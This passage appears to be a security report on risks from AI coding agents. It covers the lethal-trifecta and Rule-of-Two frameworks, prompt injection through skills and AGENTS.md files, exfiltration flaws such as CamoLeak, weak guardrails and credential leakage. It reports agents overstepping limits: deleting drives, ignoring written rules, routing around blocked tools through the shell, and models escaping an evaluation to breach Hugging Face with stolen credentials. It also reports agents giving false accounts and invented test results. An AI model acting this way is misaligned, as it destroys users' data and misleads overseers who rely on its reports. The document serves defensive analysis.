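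The rule is useful mainly because it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. Someone can apply it by listing an agent's tools. Doing so also reveals risky combinations of permissions that each looked modest to whoever approved them. An unrestricted shell on a networked laptop provides both private data and a way to send it out, so reading a single web page is enough to complete the risky combination.

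Willison (2024) described the same pattern before he named it. He discussed a leak in Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor, and listed earlier examples in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and other products. In each case, a chat assistant had access to both private and untrusted text, and could leak data through the images it displayed. GitHub fixed the leak by blocking images from untrusted sites, but Copilot Chat still had access to both private data and untrusted text.

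Suppliers tend to block the route by which data leaves, because users miss it least, but they can easily leave another route open. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a critical flaw that a researcher found in June 2025 in the Copilot Chat assistant built into GitHub. The flaw let an outsider silently extract secrets and source code from private repositories, partly by using GitHub's own infrastructure. GitHub responded by disabling images in Copilot Chat altogether. According to eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*, the assistant ran with the permissions of whoever was asking, and such an attack could leak data without triggering a company's usual controls on outgoing traffic.

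### Meta's Rule of Two

Theft is only one way to misuse an agent. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, adapts the trifecta to cover more of the others. It lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state, meaning alter something in a system, or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these within one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should validate its actions.

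A company can satisfy the rule in several ways. An agent that reads the public web could work in an empty environment with no company data. An agent that handles payroll could accept text only from the payroll staff. An agent that reads customers' emails alongside their account records could draft a summary for an employee but be unable to send or change anything.

Many agents can't do their work under these restrictions. A coding agent normally reads libraries and web pages that strangers wrote, has access to private source code and runs commands. For this kind of agent, the rule is mostly a requirement for supervision, and its value depends on how attentive the supervisor is. Copilot CLI in autopilot mode had all three properties and no supervisor, so it would have violated both rules.

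### What the two rules leave uncovered

The following cases are hypothetical, except that the first resembles the Copilot CLI test.

| Case | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A web page leads an agent to send out stored passwords | Covered | Covered |
| A support ticket leads an agent to delete records in a sensitive system, with no way to send data out | Not covered | Covered |
| A product listing leads a shopping agent that holds no private data to buy the wrong item | Not covered | Not covered, since the agent has only two of the properties |
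| An attacker's text, saved in a company knowledge base, steers a later session | Covered only if someone still counts the text as untrusted | Covered only if someone still counts the text as untrusted |
| An agent misunderstands its task and deletes a database, with no attacker | Not covered | Not covered |

Destructive actions are the largest gap in the trifecta, because an attacker can do damage without receiving any data. Of the seven GreyZone scenarios in which every run succeeded, only three involved leaking private information. In the other four, the agent sent phishing emails, removed a member from a team's workspace, deleted an audit message, and bought a product outside the category the customer had specified. Blocking every route for data to leave would not have prevented the removal, the deletion or the purchase.

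The Rule of Two covers many destructive actions because changing state is one of the properties it limits. But it lets an agent both read untrusted input and take actions, as long as the agent can't reach anything sensitive. It could therefore allow the wrong purchase. Attackers caused that purchase through listings and reviews, and an agent with no customer data could have made it too. The rule would cover this case if the payment account were classified as a sensitive system, but then almost any account worth connecting would also count as sensitive.

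Because the rule covers only one session, it can also miss text planted in an earlier one. In one GreyZone scenario, an attacker uses a group chat to plant content in a company's knowledge base on Clawith, a platform of agents for companies. This succeeded in 10 of 12 runs. An agent that consults the knowledge base a week later may have no contact with outsiders, and someone checking it against the rule would probably count the knowledge base as trusted. The rule works across sessions only if the company tracks where each piece of text came from, even after an agent has copied or summarised it.

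Both rules are still useful for identifying dangerous combinations quickly, and they don't require an estimate of how often a model will be fooled. But someone has to decide which text is trusted, and the text that comes with an agent's own extensions is easy to trust by mistake.

### Influence at installation

Employees extend agents much as they extend web browsers, by installing packages other people wrote. An extension can influence an agent through the text it adds to the prompt, the code it runs, or both.

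| Extension | Text the model may receive | Code that may run |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions for a type of task | Any programs in the package |
| Plug-in | Instructions and descriptions of new tools | The tools and helper programs it contains |
| MCP server | Descriptions of its tools, and their results | The server, on the user's machine or elsewhere |
| Software dependency | Its documentation and error messages | The library, and sometimes an installation program |

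An attacker who plants text in a web page has to get past any training the model has against following it. An attacker who writes a skill has an easier time, because the harness presents the skill to the model as guidance for the task and the user installed it for the agent to follow.

A file can gain this status without anyone installing it. Many coding agents look in the folder where they start for a file called AGENTS.md, in which a project's maintainers leave standing instructions, such as how to run the tests. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a planted AGENTS.md file that the company Forever Security reported finding in a customer's Downloads folder on 22 October 2026. It contained instructions for the agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not determine how the file had got there. In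 the company's tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

Attackers also seem to be offering fake extensions on a larger scale. On 5 December 2026, Unit 42 reported 531 web domains serving the same file, according to Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file*. The file posed as a skill for backing up projects and contained instructions for coding agents to copy a project's entire committed history to an outside server. Its safety warnings made it look like the work of a responsible developer. Unit 42 does not know whether any agent followed the instructions, so the finding is evidence that someone is attempting the attack, but does not show that it works.

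An attacker whose extension runs code doesn't need to manipulate the model. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes Adversa AI's research on four command-line tools: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Each tool reads a project's configuration files and starts the helper programs they specify, after asking for permission once in a dialog box that in most cases defaults to "yes". If a developer opens a malicious project and presses Enter, the attacker's program starts with the developer's permissions before the model makes any tool calls, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not prevent the attack.

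Malicious software libraries were also a problem long before agents. Heaton summarises Unit 42's research on a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which got into over 400 packages in npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. Once on a developer's computer, it steals cloud keys and the secrets used to deploy software. It could infect developers who had never used an agent, but agents gave it another occasion to run. Unit 42 found that it arranges to start again "whenever a developer opens a project or starts an AI coding session". Heaton warns that once such malicious settings are in a shared project, they reach every colleague who downloads the code. Deleting the infected package may therefore not be enough, and investigators need to check the agents' settings as well.

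Ordinary defences help with some of this. The package in the Downloads case was already on record as malicious, so a company that blocks known bad packages could have stopped the installation whatever the agent had read. Heaton recommends that teams review changes to agent settings as carefully as they review code. Neither measure requires understanding how a model reached its decision. But blocking known bad packages doesn't catch new malicious ones, and a review covers only the version the reviewer saw.

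### When an approval goes out of date

When a company approves an extension, it approves the version it examined. The author may later publish an update, sell the project, or lose control of the account that publishes it. A library that the extension uses may also change while the extension's own code stays the same. In all of these cases the extension remains on the company's approved list, but nobody at the company has examined the software now behind that name. Even an unchanged extension can become riskier if the agent later gets access to more systems, much as Tymshare's compiler became riskier when an engineer gave it one more permission.

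The usual remedy is to pin the extension. The user records an exact version, often as a hash (a short string computed from the contents), and the software is supposed to refuse anything that doesn't match. In September, *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported a flaw that defeated this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The owner of a plug-in's repository could replace a pinned plug-in with malicious code without the user clicking on anything.

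Suppliers can repair a faulty check, but even a working pin blocks the author's security fixes along with any malicious change. Someone therefore has to review each new version before moving the pin. A company with 30 extensions that each change once a week would have to do 1,560 reviews a year. Most companies would presumably rush some of those reviews or let updates through without them.

Pinning also can't keep an MCP server on someone else's machine from changing its behaviour, because the company's copy of the settings contains only the server's address. The operator can change what a tool does, or the tool description that goes into the model's prompt, without altering any file the company holds. A harness could store the approved descriptions and ask for approval again when one changes, but this would not detect a tool that keeps its description and starts doing something else with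 the data the agent sends it.

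## Files and shell commands: what goes wrong and why guardrails miss it

Agents also destroy files when no outsider is involved. In one case, a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear a project's cache, and the agent erased an entire drive. The user had asked for a deletion and the account had permission to carry it out, but the agent mishandled quotation marks, so the command applied to the wrong folder.

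Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including this one, and worked out what went wrong in each. They presented the results at SOSP 2026, an academic conference on operating systems. Most harnesses have guardrails against such accidents, but failings in the harness contributed to three quarters of the reported incidents. Two of the three usual guardrails check how an agent makes a request, while the harm depends on what the request does to the files.

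### How the researchers collected the reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users publicly report faults in a program. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). The collection excludes duplicate reports of the same event and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

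They then sorted the reports by how much each one established.

| Category | What the report contains | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Confirmed harm | 158 |
| Exploit | A working demonstration of an attack | 49 |
| Weakness | A flaw with no demonstrated harm | 83 |

Some reports are about guardrails that interrupt too often, rather than agents that do too much. One Claude Code user had chosen to allow all edits for a session, but the harness kept prompting for each one. This fault destroyed nothing, but it may push a user into switching the guardrail off.

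The researchers labelled causes and effects in 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290. They compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and refined their definitions as they reviewed the rest. The totals depend somewhat on those definitions. YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, the team's web summary of an earlier draft, counted the harness as a cause in 226 reports, eight more than the final paper did.

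### What happened to the files

The impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits. Each percentage excludes reports with no information on that outcome, such as whether the user recovered the files, so each row below has its own denominator.

| Question | Share of reports where the answer is known |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
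| Where was the harm? | Inside the project 58%, outside it 42% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on unaware 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with considerable effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

Overwriting was more common than deletion. Agents replaced working source code with placeholders, emptied files, or replaced real data with generated data. This can be harder to spot than a missing folder because the file is still there under the same name. Deleted code can also go unnoticed if an error message disappears along with the faulty lines. Most users in the study noticed the damage at once, but the study relied on user reports, which leave out damage that nobody noticed.

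The harm outside the project affected system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) and secrets (13%). Confining every agent to its project folder would have prevented much of this, but it would also have stopped legitimate work. Programs keep their settings in the user's home folder, and tools that install software libraries write to shared folders. One agent had to edit a settings file outside the project to install an MCP server. The agent corrupted the file and then deleted it, along with the user's other server settings and access tokens.

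In 40% of the reports where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover. The worst losses were personal files with no backup. In one case, Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, destroyed 110 sensitive legal documents while moving them. Apple's iCloud can keep a document's contents online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals, leaving only empty copies.

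Programmers have more protection because most use Git, which records successive versions of a project. But Git saves only the work a programmer has committed, and it skips files the programmer has told it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, so an agent can delete the history along with the project's files.

An agent's own report does not reliably show whether any of this has happened. One agent stated "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. In the agent loop, the model receives only a command's output, and a successful deletion usually prints nothing, which helps explain the error. Other false reports, which are harder to excuse, included invented test results and recovery steps that never took place. A manager who reads only the agent's summary could approve work that has destroyed something.

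### Model, harness and user

Across all 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues traced the causes to the model that chooses an action, the harness that carries it out, and the user who approves it.

| Where the failure arose | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Model (168)** | The wrong action | 130 |
| | Instructions not followed | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| **Harness (218)** | A guardrail failed | 147 |
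| | Fixed rules too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| **User (105)** | Approved everything automatically | 80 |
| | Approved a request that did not show its effect | 31 |

The three totals add up to 491 because many of the 290 reports, at least 101, have more than one of the three causes. For example, a model might choose the wrong folder in a session where the filter has no rule against the command and the user has turned off approval prompts.

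The harness total of 218 reports is the largest, but it includes the 83 weaknesses, many of which only describe a faulty guardrail, so it can't be read as the number of times harnesses let harm through. At least 86 of the 158 incidents (54%) must have involved the harness, even if every weakness and every exploit did too.

In the largest group of the model's wrong actions (76 reports), the agent pursued the wrong goal. One agent, reorganising a folder of teaching resources, deleted the files it couldn't categorise when it was supposed to archive them. In another 50 reports, the goal was right but the agent went too far. A user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. In 27 reports, the agent used a tool incorrectly, as in the Antigravity case.

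The 56 reports of unfollowed instructions matter to any company that plans to control agents with written rules, because in 38 of them the model had the instruction in its prompt and ignored it. One Claude Code agent permanently deleted three days of saved work with a command that the project's rules prohibited. When asked about it, the agent replied that it concentrates on the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules." That reply may not accurately explain what happened inside the model.

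In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt when it summarised a long session. Better models may ignore fewer instructions, but they can't follow one that is missing from the prompt. The harness would have to restore the rules after each summary or enforce them itself.

Writing more rules for an agent doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. One user had over 30 pages of rules, and the agent still repeatedly edited infrastructure files without the permission the rules required. Rules can also interfere with the work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents with and without a rules file. Codex CLI's pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% when it had the file, although it passed every test with a neutral file instead. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, so the drop may be specific to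 Codex CLI.

Prompt injection appears in only 21 of the 290 reports, about 7%. That share partly reflects how the researchers found their cases. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 agent incidents, includes events from vendors' own evaluations, and prompt injection accounts for 27 of its 67 coding-agent incidents, or 40%. But among the catalogue's 72 incidents outside test environments, the most common harm was data loss (32), followed by data disclosure (10).

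These results are compatible because researchers look for injection and find it, while users report the files they have lost. A successful theft may leave no sign for a user to report. In Zhong and colleagues' study, security researchers reported the cases that the affected user never noticed, which were typically silent thefts of credentials. The 7% figure therefore does not measure how common injection is, but it does show that agents cause a great deal of damage without it. A company that completely solved prompt injection would still need to protect its files from ordinary mistakes.

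### Three guardrails

The first common guardrail is a set of rules on the harness's built-in file tools. The harness can allow a request, refuse it or ask the user, depending on the file path.

Agents also need the shell because built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations. Harnesses offer a filter that compares the text of each shell command with a list of patterns. It might allow a command that lists files, require approval for one that publishes code, and block one that erases a disk.

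The third guardrail is a sandbox, which restricts the files that a command can reach while it runs, however the command is worded.

Zhong and colleagues compared these guardrails in six harnesses.

| Harness | Changing project files with built-in tools | Default filter rules for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | About 150 | Off unless the user turns it on |
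| Codex CLI | Allows | 120 | On, but can offer to rerun a failed command outside it |
| OpenCode | Allows | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | 75 | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Allows | None | On, but can offer to rerun a failed command outside it |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | 122 | Off unless the user turns it on |

Two developers at the same company could therefore give two agents the same instruction and get quite different protection. A long list of filter rules can still omit the command that causes the damage, so the number of rules is a poor measure of protection.

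Rules on built-in tools fail mainly because they don't apply to the shell. Of the 290 reports, 77 involve this gap. A user might forbid the agent to read a folder of credentials, and the harness would then block the reading tool from opening those files. But a shell command that reads the same file runs through a different program, which doesn't check the rule. The agent may use the shell this way without trying to evade the rule, because it receives the refusal as a tool result, much like an error message, and models learn to respond to errors by trying another way to finish the task.

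So this guardrail protects a file against only one form of request. The user who wrote the rule presumably wanted to keep the agent from reading the credentials, whichever tool it used.

Filters are supposed to close the gap, but they contributed to 52 reports. A filter identifies a command by its wording, and rule writers can't anticipate every wording that would delete a given file. An approved command can also do harm when its arguments or environment change.

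Sandboxes do better on this point because they block access to files outside their boundary however a command is worded. But the boundary is hard to place, and this contributed to 41 reports. A sandbox can block test suites and builds that need files elsewhere, and it doesn't protect anything inside the boundary. A user who posted *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* on OpenAI's forum had turned on full access because the sandboxed agent struggled to create ordinary files, and later found about 240 gigabytes of data missing.

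Loose and strict settings can both lead to lost work. Zhong and colleagues classify 130 reports under "rigid policy". In some, agents had standing permission to change anything in the project and used it to discard unsaved work. In another, a Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### The same text with a different effect

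The study's main example of what a filter can miss is an ordinary software build. An agent runs `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling a program written in Rust. Most programs use libraries that other people wrote, and a Rust library can include a build script, a small program that runs on the developer's computer during compilation.

Suppose one of the libraries is malicious. Its script reads the developer's private key for logging in to servers and changes the settings that the shell loads when it starts. The filter checks only the command `cargo build`, which developers type many times a day. If the harness asks the developer for approval, the prompt shows only that command. The operating system lets the script read the key because the script runs under the developer's account. The build may well succeed, and neither the agent nor the developer detects that anything else happened.

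The developer in this example approved the command, but nobody reviewed the library script it ran, which did the damage. Blocking the command is not realistic, because an agent that can't build the program can't test its changes.

Accidents follow the same pattern. In the table below, the build example comes from the researchers, and the next two rows come from reports they collected.

| What the text asks for | What the developer expects | What else it can do |
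|---|---|---|
| Build the program | Compile the code | Run a library's script, which reads a private key |
| Delete everything in the current folder | Clear out old build files | Delete the project, because the shell has moved to the project's main folder |
| Delete the item named "~" | Remove a stray file with that name | Delete the home folder, because the shell reads an unquoted "~" as its abbreviation |
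| Delete a database table | Remove a temporary table | Remove a table the business depends on |

The last row is based on a case in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026). Three developers on one team had turned off approval for individual commands because it slowed their agents down. Their computers held credentials for the company's production databases. During routine debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. Both tables were temporary, and the developers had made them recently and planned to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and didn't treat the deletions as security incidents.

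But no control in that company could distinguish a temporary table from a critical one before the deletion ran. A filter could have prevented a disastrous deletion only by blocking all table deletions, which would also have stopped two legitimate actions. The command doesn't contain the information needed to separate the two cases, which is in the database and in the developer's memory of what the table was for.

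Zhong and colleagues also tested how agents handle misleading commands. They built 11 projects, each with 10 to 41 lines of code, in which a routine command did hidden damage. One cleanup script also deleted documentation, and one linter, a program that checks code for faults, deleted source files. The damaging instructions were in a single readable script in three projects and in compiled programs whose source code was missing in three others.

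Claude Code and Copilot each allowed the damage in 10 of the 11 projects. Gemini allowed it in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex first ran each command in its sandbox, where the command failed, and then asked the user for permission to run it outside. The researchers did not count this as a success, because the request showed the command but not the damage it would do.

The result suggests that agents, like most developers, trust commands that look routine, since they could have read the simplest scripts in full before running them. Better information also appears to help. Claude Code reversed the damage by itself in eight of the 11 projects when YoloFS, an experimental filesystem built by the researchers, showed it which files each command had changed. However, the projects were designed to contain hidden side effects, and each harness was tested with one early-2026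 model, so the results don't indicate how often real commands hide such effects.

### What a filter can still do

Command filters are still useful. An agent that makes an honest error has no reason to disguise it and will probably delete a folder with the usual command, which a filter can easily recognise. A filter should therefore work better against accidents than against an attacker who has studied its rules. It also takes few resources and can ask for confirmation when a second look would help most.

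The 52 reports prove that filters let some dangerous commands through, but the study can't show what proportion. When a filter stops a deletion, the user has nothing to report, so the collection contains the failures and almost none of the successes.

More rules would narrow the gap but not close it. A filter that judged every command by its effect would have to predict what any program will do before it runs. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can do that in all cases. A filter could block whatever it can't analyse, but then it would block most builds and tests.

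Harnesses therefore pass many doubtful cases to the user, who often has no better information than the filter. In one of the study's examples, a user asked Codex to replace a word in one file. Codex presented a multi-line shell script for approval and offered to stop asking about the editing command it contained. Accepting that offer would have approved the same kind of edit to any file. Some users who face hundreds of such requests in a session approve everything automatically, and this contributed to 80 of the reports.

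### What the counts leave open

The study has no figure for how often people use these agents, so it can't give a rate of harm. The 290 reports might come from agents that fail once in a thousand sessions or once in ten million. Like OpenClaw's advisories, the counts also can't be used to rank the products, because Claude Code's 97 reports and Copilot's 28 may reflect the number of users as much as any difference in safety.

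The collection also combines 158 incidents, in which accidents caused harm, with 49 exploits, which researchers staged to show what an agent can do under attack. The published impact percentages don't separate the two. This probably matters most for leaked secrets, because researchers are more likely to look for a leak than users are to notice one. Companies may also be underrepresented, because they have good reasons not to describe a lost database on a public forum.

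A study of files will also miss other kinds of damage. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined a separate set of reports about coding agents and counted 411 incidents of system degradation, 170 of data loss and 101 of security breaches. It rated nearly 60% of its confirmed incidents as high or critical severity. Bug fixing and system configuration accounted for over 65% of the incidents, which fits the pattern in Zhong and colleagues' reports of things breaking when people asked for useful, ordinary changes.

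### Changes since March 2026

Suppliers keep revising their harnesses, so some of the defaults in the study are already out of date. The best-documented changes are in Codex, and several followed a new round of deletions.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that Codex had deleted users' files while running the GPT-5.6 model. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes how AI investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder during a cleanup task. A second agent, meant to review the work, ran the deletion, and Shumer stopped it too late.

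Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The shell stores the location of the user's home folder in a variable called `$HOME`. The model tried to set this variable to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This is another case where a command's text was a poor guide to its effect, because what it would delete depended on the value of `$HOME` at that moment.

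Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly occurred in full-access mode, with no sandbox and no automatic review. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, goes further and states that no reported deletion took place behind the sandbox or approval prompts. Both accounts support using the sandbox. Vaughan also cites one of the few estimates of how often models act destructively. According to OpenAI's documentation, the rate in internal simulations was 0.019% for GPT-5.6, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If the GPT-5.6 figure were a rate per session, a company with 5,000 sessions a day would see about one case daily. The increase is also a reason not to assume that each new model will be less destructive than the last.

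OpenAI promised more safeguards and began steering users towards safer permission modes, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. By late August, Codex was checking the target of a deletion before carrying it out, and OpenAI had closed off a way for users to enter full-access mode by accident. Those details come from Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's summary of other reporting, so they are less certain. Checking the target is a sensible fix because it examines what the command will delete.

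Codex's general settings changed too. In March, OpenAI's documentation described a `--full-auto` option that let the agent edit files and run commands in its working folder without asking. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of August OpenAI had removed that option, retired a stricter mode that some users relied on to review every change, and made its sandboxes fail closed, meaning that a sandbox blocks an action if the sandbox itself breaks. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a separate change that prevents the agent from using credentials in a project the user has not marked as trusted.

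With these changes, protection depends more on the sandbox and less on how commands are worded. But users who still want to approve particular actions inside the sandbox now have to write rules that match the opening words of a command, and those rules have the same blind spot as the earlier filter.

Other harnesses may also have changed, and reports of deletions have continued. In August, Claude erased a developer's 700-gigabyte home folder during a test of safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. In September, Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, which would have left a developer watching the screen little time to notice the mistake. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled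 Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which look like folders but lead to folders stored elsewhere.

Nobody has repeated the full study on the current versions. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (October 2026) notes that earlier comparisons covered few products and underrepresented closed-source harnesses. A company choosing an agent therefore can't rely on the March settings, or on a supplier's announcement that it has fixed a problem. It can learn more by using a disposable machine to run the version it intends to deploy, and comparing the files before and after each task.

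## Secrets the agent can read

Comparing files before and after a task shows what an agent changed but not what it read, because reading a password leaves the file unchanged. Zhong and colleagues therefore probably undercounted leaked secrets, which they found in 17% of the cases where the agent's action was known. Leaking a secret is also more dangerous than leaking most files, because a copy can give access to systems that nobody connected to the agent.

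### Where secrets sit on a working machine

Developers' tools log in to databases, cloud accounts and code hosts many times a day. To avoid asking for a password each time, they keep secrets where a program can fetch them.

| Place | What it holds | How an agent can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Keys a project uses to call outside services, often in a file named `.env` | Opens the file, or runs a command that prints it |
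| Environment variables | Named values a program receives when it starts, such as a database password | Inherits them from the terminal where the developer launched the harness |
| Command-line logins | Tokens that cloud, GitHub and npm tools save after one login | Reads the saved token, or runs the tool, which is already logged in |
| Browser sessions | Cookies that keep the developer logged in to websites | Operates the logged-in browser, or sometimes copies the cookies |

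*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) says the credentials that coding agents inherit include a server login key, a GitHub token, a cloud profile and an npm token. File permissions that keep out the computer's other users don't keep out an agent running under the developer's account.

Secrets are safer in an operating system's password store, which can prompt the user before releasing them, or in a security chip, which can hold a key that no program can copy. But an agent can often use a key without reading it, for example by running a tool that the developer has already unlocked. These stores therefore protect better against theft than against misuse on the same machine.

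*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, from the secret-detection vendor GitGuardian, analyses data that an earlier npm worm stole from 6,943 such machines. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, or at least 4.8 per machine on average. These secrets appeared 294,842 times, so each had about nine copies on average to find and remove. However, 59% of the machines were automated build machines rather than personal computers, so the average per machine may not describe a developer's laptop.

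### Keys in the agent's own settings

Connecting an agent to more services usually adds secrets. An MCP server that searches a database has to log in to it, and the simplest method is to paste the password into the agent's settings file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) still worked. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell users to put keys directly into these files.

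According to GitGuardian, Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working secrets and PostgreSQL connection strings made up 14%. A connection string gives a database's address and often includes the username and password, so anyone who finds one may need nothing else to log in.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, and its figures can't give a leak rate without a count of the files it searched. But the number of working secrets could be higher than reported, because a scanner can't test every type automatically. The search covered only public code, and GitGuardian considers internal repositories about six times as likely to contain secrets.

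An analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which Ganesan cites, suggests why these files contain so many secrets. Of those servers, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, which lets a user grant an application limited access without giving it a password. These figures count each server once, however many people use it.

### Access for whoever presents the token

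Most of these secrets are bearer tokens or work like them. A service that receives a bearer token checks whether it is genuine and still valid, and what it permits, but not whether the sender is the person it was issued to. Ganesan notes that anyone who holds such a secret can use it from any machine, for anything it permits.

A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, often doesn't help, because the developer entered the code before the service issued the token, and the service may not require another. Reading one token can therefore turn access to a laptop into access to a cloud account, which can continue after the laptop is switched off.

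Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a 2025 theft from a cryptocurrency organisation that began on a developer's workstation. The attackers probably used the workstation's logged-in sessions and stored credentials to enter the company's cloud. They later found a database password in the environment variables of a program in that cloud, and used it to take over customers' accounts and withdraw several million dollars. People directed this theft, but an agent on the same workstation could have had access to the same sessions and credentials.

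Agents have also used stolen credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. GitGuardian explains that the models took credentials from a compromised system and reused them to move further into the company's network. The credentials worked for the models just as they had for Hugging Face's own software.

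Some newer tokens work only with a second key that stays on the original device, so a copied token is useless elsewhere. But Ganesan points out that OAuth and MCP authorisation still issue ordinary bearer tokens by default.

### From the file to an outsider

A secret can pass through several stages on its way from the file to an outsider, and the company has less control over the copies at each stage.

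| Stage | Who may now have a copy | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The secret sits in a file | The company | Move it or block the agent's access |
| A tool reads it | The harness on the company's machine | Remove it from the output before the model receives it |
| It enters the model's context | The model provider, if the model runs remotely | Ask the provider to delete it |
| The harness or another system logs it | Anyone who can read the logs or their backups | Find and erase every copy |
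| It leaves in an email, a public comment or a web request | The recipient and anyone they share it with | Revoke the secret |

An agent can take a secret through the first three stages without anyone asking for it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those on a large public marketplace. The researchers searched the skills' text and code for secrets, then ran suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials. Of the skills examined, 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials; 83 of these were malicious and 437 leaked them through carelessness.

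Debugging messages accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues classed as vulnerabilities. To check that a key has loaded, a programmer may add a line that prints it. An ordinary program prints the key on the programmer's own screen, but in an agent the printed key becomes part of the prompt. The model can then repeat it in an answer or a tool call, and the harness may send it again on every later cycle.

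Exposure can't be undone once a copy of the secret reaches someone the company can't compel to delete it. With a remote model, the company already depends on another organisation at the third stage, although a provider under contract is a much smaller risk than an unknown recipient. Deleting the original achieves little once a secret has been public. Chen and colleagues found that credentials removed from 107 original code repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies.

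A company can make a leaked password worthless by revoking it, which it can't do with a leaked customer record. But revocation can't undo anything someone has already used the password to read or change.

### A 15-minute token and a long-lived key

The exposure window is the time from when someone copies a secret until it stops working. If an agent leaks a token that is valid for 15 minutes five minutes after a service issues it, the window is 10 minutes. If the agent leaks a key with no expiry date, and the company takes 30 days to discover the leak and revoke the key, the window is 4,320 times as long.

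| When the thief first tries the secret | 15-minute token | Long-lived key |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes after the leak | Works | Works |
| 2 hours after the leak | Has expired | Works |
| 29 days after the leak | Has expired | Works |

The token expires even if nobody notices the leak, but the key works until someone discovers the leak and revokes it. That may take longer than thirty days. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

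Giving a token a short lifetime mainly protects against attackers who are slow to use it. Software that makes one request a second can make 600 in ten minutes, enough to copy records or, if the token permits it, create a new key that lasts longer. An attacker who still controls the machine can also take the next token when it arrives.

Google Cloud describes attackers who began with a compromised npm package and gained full administrator permissions in a company's Amazon cloud account in less than 72 hours. They abused a trust relationship based on OpenID Connect, a system that build software can use to get temporary cloud credentials instead of storing a permanent key. The temporary credentials didn't prevent the damage because their permissions were too broad.

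### The Nx compromise

The slow response to a theft in August 2025 shows how long exposure can last in practice. Nx, a tool for building software, is installed about six million times a week. On 26 August, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm. In *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, Strumpflohner reports that they remained available for four hours. The project required reviews of code changes, but the token let the attackers publish without going through its release process.

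The packages searched developers' machines for secrets and uploaded what they found to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 different secrets, including GitHub and npm tokens and keys for Amazon's cloud and OpenAI. About half still worked when GitGuardian checked.

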